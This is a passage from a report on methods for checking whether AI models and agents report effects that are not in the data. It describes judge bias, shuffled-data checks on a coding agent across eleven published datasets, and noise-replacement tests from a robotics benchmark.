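A grader's errors can also depend on a model's writing style. If the grader treats long, confident replies as stronger claims, it will overstate the false alarm rate of a model that writes that way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against assuming that one set of error rates applies to every model. It also warns that a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

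This risk remains even when a model's grades agree closely with people's. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests on uncorrected grades. For ratings on a scale, false positives were often most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because close agreement leaves little random variation in the grades, so even a slight bias becomes statistically significant. Arawjo proposes correcting the results with a random sample of human grades. The software for this requires at least 15, but a test of false alarms should have far more, for the reason shown in the previous example.

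Agreement between several model graders is even weaker evidence, because they can share a bias. The three graders in *FactoryBench* all agreed on 87.5% of 6,617 answers, but most answers scored zero, which made agreement easy. The most lenient grader's average score was still about 1.5 times the strictest grader's.

### Real data without a known answer

Simulated readings may lack the quirks of real ones. A researcher can instead shuffle real data, which destroys any relationship in them, and compare a model's answers before and after. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*.

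One test used 11 datasets from published research, each with a question that the agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Shuffling every column separately created null data by breaking the links between columns, such as the link between a football player's skin tone and that player's red cards.

Rewolinski and colleagues also made changes that should not affect a careful analyst. They added irrelevant columns, hid or swapped the column names, or began the question by stating a strong belief that the answer was yes or no. For each of these five changes, the agent analysed each dataset 20 times with the real data and 20 times with shuffled data, giving 100 runs of each kind per dataset.

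Two checks summarise the answers. A dataset passes the Yes check if the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the spread of answers on real and shuffled data:

overlap = area shared by the two distributions of answers

An overlap of 0 means the answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. A dataset passes if its overlap is below 0.2.

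| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
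| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect contests between monkey groups? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic people read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
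| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's tendency to copy the majority vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks and five passed neither. The agent's average answer to the questions about those last five was no, so they are not evidence that it usually invents effects. But relying on one run was dangerous, because for every dataset, including those five, at least one run on real data gave a yes.

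On the school dataset, the agent leaned towards yes, but its answers were not clearly separated from those on noise. Its average answers on real and shuffled data were 39 points apart, compared with 24 for mortgages. The dataset failed the check because the answers on the real data varied so much, with a standard deviation of 20. The failure therefore shows that the agent was inconsistent, not that it tended to say yes to noise. The result also depends on the chosen cutoff of 0.2, since the dataset would have passed at 0.3.

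Average answers on shuffled data were well below 50 throughout, but some runs still reported an effect. Rewolinski and colleagues traced most of these false alarms to two mistakes. In one, the agent misread p-values. It compared affairs among people with and without children and obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are far from significant, but it answered 80 and said the data provided evidence of an effect.

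In the other, the agent ran several tests and relied on the most favourable. It found no significant effect of age on children's copying, and no sign that culture affected whether they copied anyone. But some places differed in how often children followed the majority, so it answered 70.

The nut-cracking example is less clear. The agent found p-values of 0.012 for sex, 0.308 for age and 0.144 for help, and answered 60. The test it used suited the data better than the alternatives, and 0.012 would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three factors. This looks more like a false positive, which any test at the 5% level sometimes produces, combined with a generous reading of a question about all three factors.

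The leading statements had little effect on average. The five kinds of change together explained less than 6% of the variation in answers for every dataset. The answers for schools varied so much, though, that the optimistic and sceptical versions could still differ by about 15 points. Liu's agents responded much more strongly to a sentence about earlier research. One likely reason is that Rewolinski and colleagues told their agent to base its answer on statistical significance, while Liu let the agents choose their own standard.

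The agent judged its own reliability poorly. A second copy of the agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data. Repeating the analysis was more informative. For eight of the datasets, 5 to 10 runs usually gave the same classification as all 100, but the school dataset needed more than 50 and the mortgage dataset about 100.

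Rewolinski and colleagues also tested the checks on artificial outcomes. When the outcomes were pure noise, every dataset failed both checks, and answers generally became more positive as the researchers added a real effect. When the comparison data contained a weak effect that explained 1% of the variation, the football and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks. A health app could similarly test whether a change is large enough to matter by comparing real readings with readings that contain a 1-beat change.

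These checks need adjusting for repeated measurements. Shuffling a person's daily heart rates would remove any trend, but it would also remove the correlation between neighbouring days (autocorrelation), making the null data unrealistically easy for the model. Shuffling whole weeks would preserve most of that correlation, but the researcher would first have to remove slow movements over the year, because shuffling would turn them into sudden jumps between weeks.

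### Replacing real readings with noise

Another check keeps the questions but replaces the data with noise, to find out whether a model is using the data at all. *FactoryBench* tried this with four models and 400 questions about robots. Each series kept its first value, and each later value was the previous one plus a random step. A model whose score stays the same may be answering from the wording of the question alone.

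On questions about what would have happened in a different situation, all four models lost 8 to 18 points and fell below chance, so they must have been using the readings. Scores on the simplest questions hardly changed, but they had little room to fall because they were already close to or below chance with the real data. The small change is therefore weak evidence for what *FactoryBench* suggests, that those questions could be answered largely from their wording.

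The result closest to an invented trend came from open-ended questions about whether a machine had a fault. GPT-5.1 scored 7.6% with the real data, almost entirely by correctly reporting no fault in normal recordings. With the random data, it reported faults for the same recordings and scored 0%.

It would be unfair to call all of these false alarms. The readings wandered in a way that a healthy robot's would not, so it was reasonable to answer that something was wrong, even though the answer key listed the recording as normal. In the main evaluation, which used real recordings, GPT-5.1 correctly reported no fault in only 14% of the normal recordings. That is better evidence of false alarms, but it may come from only a handful of recordings, because the 143 questions of this type covered 24 different causes.

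A test for invented trends should therefore use replacement noise that resembles an unchanged person's readings, with the same average, spread and autocorrelation. The researcher could then add real changes of known size to some series and score the model's replies in the same way as for fully simulated series. The noise could also come from shuffling the order of the weeks in a person's own record, which would preserve patterns that a simulation might miss, such as higher readings at weekends.
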